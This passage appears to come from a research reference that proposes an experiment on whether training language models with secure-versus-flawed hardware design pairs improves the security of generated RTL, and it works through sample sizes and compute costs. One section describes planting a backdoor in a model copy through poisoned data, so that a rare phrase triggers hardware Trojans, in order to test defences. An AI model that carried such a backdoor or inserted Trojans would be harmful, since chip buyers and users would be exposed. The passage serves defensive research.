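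A leak would also be more harmful if the data contained flaws. A model that reproduced the insecure half of a pair could show an attacker how to break a chip that the company has already sold. Private designs are therefore more useful for testing than for training. The company could run each model on its own computers, simulate the results and publish only the scores. No model would be trained on the designs, so none could memorise them.

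### A proposed experiment

The experiment described here is this reference's own proposal, and no published study appears to have carried it out. Its main comparison is between four versions of one model. All four train on the same functional specifications and the same secure designs, and only the rejected answer changes:

| Training | Wanted answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code only | Secure design | None |
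| Accidental flaws | Secure design | Careless version |
| Deliberate flaws | Secure design | Version with a Trojan |
| Both | Secure design | Careless version in half the records, Trojan in the other half |

If the model trained on accidental flaws writes more secure designs than the one trained only on secure code, the insecure examples probably taught it something that secure code alone did not.

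Another possible explanation is that the secure-code model trains only by imitation, while the others also learn from comparisons, which might help regardless of what the rejected answer contains. A fifth version could settle this by using ordinary bugs, such as a cipher that skips a round, as the rejected answers. All versions should train for the same number of steps. The first differing token should be marked in the rejected answer so that the missing lines in the careless version still count.

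The experiment also needs two baselines, the original model with the plain prompt and the original model with SecRTL-Gen's self-analysis prompt. Training is worthwhile only if it beats the self-analysis prompt. Running everything on both a small and a large model would also help, since the two seem to fail for different reasons.

**To test for accidental flaws**, the researchers would give each model functional specifications for new modules. The main score would be the share of designs that pass both testbenches. Much of the experiment's value comes from testing models on weaknesses held out of their training. The researchers could divide the weaknesses into five families, train five times with a different family left out each time, and test each model on the family it never saw. Together, the five runs would score every test design on a weakness that was unseen in training.

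**Testing for deliberate flaws** takes more preparation, because a normal model rarely writes a Trojan when asked for ordinary hardware. The researchers would first train a copy of the starting model on poisoned data, so that a rare phrase in the request makes it write a Trojan. They would then give this copy the same four kinds of training, leaving out the phrase, and count how often the phrase still produces a Trojan. Some of the planted Trojans should be of a type that the training pairs don't include, such as one that disables the module when all the pairs involve leaks.

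A second test could ask each model to add an unrelated feature to a module that already contains a Trojan. Training on Trojans might help more here, because the malicious code is in the model's input. A model succeeds if it adds the feature and either removes the Trojan or reports it.

If all four trained models scored about the same, secure examples would be enough and developers wouldn't need to collect flaws. If training on accidental flaws helped only with the families of weakness seen in training, developers would need pairs for every weakness they care about. If training on Trojans reduced neither the hidden backdoor nor the Trojans in existing code, vulnerability pairs would be the wrong tool against deliberate attacks, and researchers should work instead on defences that filter data or act while the model writes.

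### How many designs would it take?

Suppose secure code alone brings a model to 35% of designs that pass both testbenches, and adding accidental flaws brings it to 45%, about the level of the self-analysis prompt. Chance could produce a difference of ten points in a small test. Researchers usually want a test that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detects a real one at least 80% of the time. This second figure is the test's power. If each model gets its own set of independent tasks, the number of tasks per model is

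$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2275+0.2475)}{0.1^2} \approx 370$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 98 designs per model, the same formula gives a smallest detectable rise of about 20 points, from 35% to 55%.

SecRTL-Gen has 392 tasks, which looks like enough. But these are 98 designs in four languages, and a model that forgets to clear a key in Verilog will probably forget in VHDL too. If results for the same design in different languages have a correlation of $\rho$, the 392 tasks carry as much information as

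$$\frac{392}{1+3\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, that is 157, and at $\rho = 0.8$ it is 115. Yang and colleagues treat all 392 as separate cases when they test whether RTL-Obliger beats its rivals with each model. Most of their differences are so clear that this hardly matters. The smallest one, a lead of 4.4 points over RESCUE with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, might not be significant if the tasks were strongly correlated.

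Testing all models on the same designs lowers the number. Tasks that both models pass, or both fail, then say nothing about which is better, and only the disagreements count. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that only the new model passes and $c$ the share that only the old one passes. The number of tasks needed is about

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{b+c}+0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\big)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

For the same rise of ten points, this gives:

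| Only the new model passes | Only the old model passes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 19% | About 380 |
| 20% | 10% | About 230 |
| 15% | 5% | About 155 |
| 12% | 2% | About 110 |

The first row applies if the two models' results are unrelated. Even then, testing both models on the same 380 tasks takes fewer tasks than giving each its own set, which would require about 740 in total. The lower rows are more likely, because the models start from the same weights and models tend to leave out the same protections every time. A pilot with 50 designs would give a rough estimate of $b$ and $c$.

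The proposed experiment compares three kinds of flawed data with secure code alone, and any of the three comparisons could produce a false result by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by three, which raises the number of designs needed in the third row from about 155 to about 205. Running each model several times on every design makes the scores steadier but doesn't remove the need for more designs. The researchers should also repeat each training run with different random seeds, since two runs on identical data can differ.

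About 205 designs would be too few to judge each family of weakness separately. The largest families in SecRTL-Gen have 26 designs each, enough to detect only a rise of about 35 points or more, and the smallest has seven. Pooling the held-out families, as proposed, would show whether training transfers in general, but not which weaknesses it transfers to.

The computing would be affordable. Four kinds of training, five held-out families and three random seeds make 60 training runs, and the backdoored copy needs another 60. SafeCoder took 7 to 17 hours per run on one graphics processor with models of up to 7 billion parameters, so 120 runs would take roughly 840 to 2,040 hours. The test set would be harder to produce, because it would have to be about twice the size of SecRTL-Gen, in which three engineers reviewed every case. The 532 modules in the four open chips might not contain enough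 suitable designs, so engineers would probably have to write some. The training pairs could come from sources that need less of engineers' time, such as HardSecBench's tasks and language models that insert flaws, as long as every pair passes the checks.
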